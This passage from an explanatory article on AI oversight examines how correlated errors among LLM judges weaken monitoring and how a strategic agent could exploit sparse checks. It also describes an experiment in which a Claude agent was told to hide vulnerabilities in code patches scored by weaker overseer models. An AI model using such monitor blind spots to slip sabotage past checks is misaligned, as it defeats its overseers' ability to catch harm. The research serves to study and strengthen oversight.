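| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong at once on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these items, so some of the apparent errors are matters of opinion, but differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of it.

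The frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. The correlation was lowest, at 0.07, when a frontier model was paired with a small one, but mixed panels weren't always more accurate. On one dataset, a mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

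When two judges have the same basic error rate, THERP's *a* equals the correlation between their errors. The correlations above therefore put the three frontier models slightly above high dependence on THERP's scale, and Kohli's panel between moderate and high.

An overseer that shares its agent's blind spots catches fewer of the agent's errors than its overall accuracy suggests. If an agent and an overseer are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the THERP formula gives about a 60% chance that the overseer misses an error by the agent. Kim and colleagues observed the same tendency when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

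In the release game, a check always stops a departure. If checks missed 60% of departures, checking would be worthwhile only when the agent departed in more than about one in 400 releases, rather than one in 1,000. A strategic agent would then depart two and a half times as often, and the overseer would have to check half of all releases instead of a fifth. These figures rely on a correlation measured on judging answers, and monitors that look for harmful actions may share more or fewer of their errors.

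Majority voting is also only one way to use several monitors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An overseer could therefore halt whenever any monitor objects. If 15 monitors each raised false alarms independently on 1% of harmless actions, this rule would stop about 14% of those actions. It would stop fewer if the false alarms coincided, so correlation helps somewhat here.

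### A bound that doesn't assume independence

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach from their Oversight Game. An agent proposes several actions and scores each by its own preferences. One of the options is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several overseers then score the same actions. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of how far its score is from the default's. The system takes the action with the highest value of

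agent's score − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the system is.

Let *B* be the most by which any action can beat the default on the agent's own score, and let κ be the smallest penalty that error-free overseers give any harmful action. A λ of *B*/κ is enough to prevent every harmful action. If each overseer's scores can be wrong by up to some amount, and these amounts add up to σ, then errors in scoring the harmful action and the default can together shrink the penalty by up to 2σ. The required λ rises to at most *B*/(κ − 2σ).

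With *B* = 1 and κ = 2, a λ of 0.5 is enough when the overseers are perfect. If ten overseers are each wrong by up to 0.05, σ is 0.5 and the required λ is at most 1. If each is wrong by up to 0.1, 2σ equals κ and the guarantee no longer holds.

The bound adds up the worst possible errors, so it holds even if every overseer is wrong in the same direction at once. But it accounts only for the size of an error, not its probability. An overseer that usually scores actions accurately but occasionally rates a dangerous one as harmless has a large error by this measure, no matter how rarely that happens.

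In practice nobody knows σ, so the method raises λ after harm and lowers it slightly after each safe step. Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each task, and half the time it was told to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches, each seeing a random sample of four files. The system deployed a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of tasks when the target was 5%, and in 1.3% when the target was 1%.

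All ten overseers were the same model, so they probably shared many of their errors. The method doesn't require knowing how many, but it does require someone to observe afterwards whether each action did harm. If those observations consistently understate the harm, the true rate of harm can exceed the target by the same amount.

Safety also reduced the number of tasks solved. At the 5% target, the system's patches solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% if it always chose the safe default and 29.0% if it ignored the overseers.

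The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so over a finite run the harm rate can exceed the target by an amount inversely proportional to the number of steps. If λ starts at zero, adjusts at the experiment's speed, and makes the system always choose the default once it reaches 1, this possible excess falls below 0.037% only after about 11,700 steps. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it learns caution from the harm it allows.
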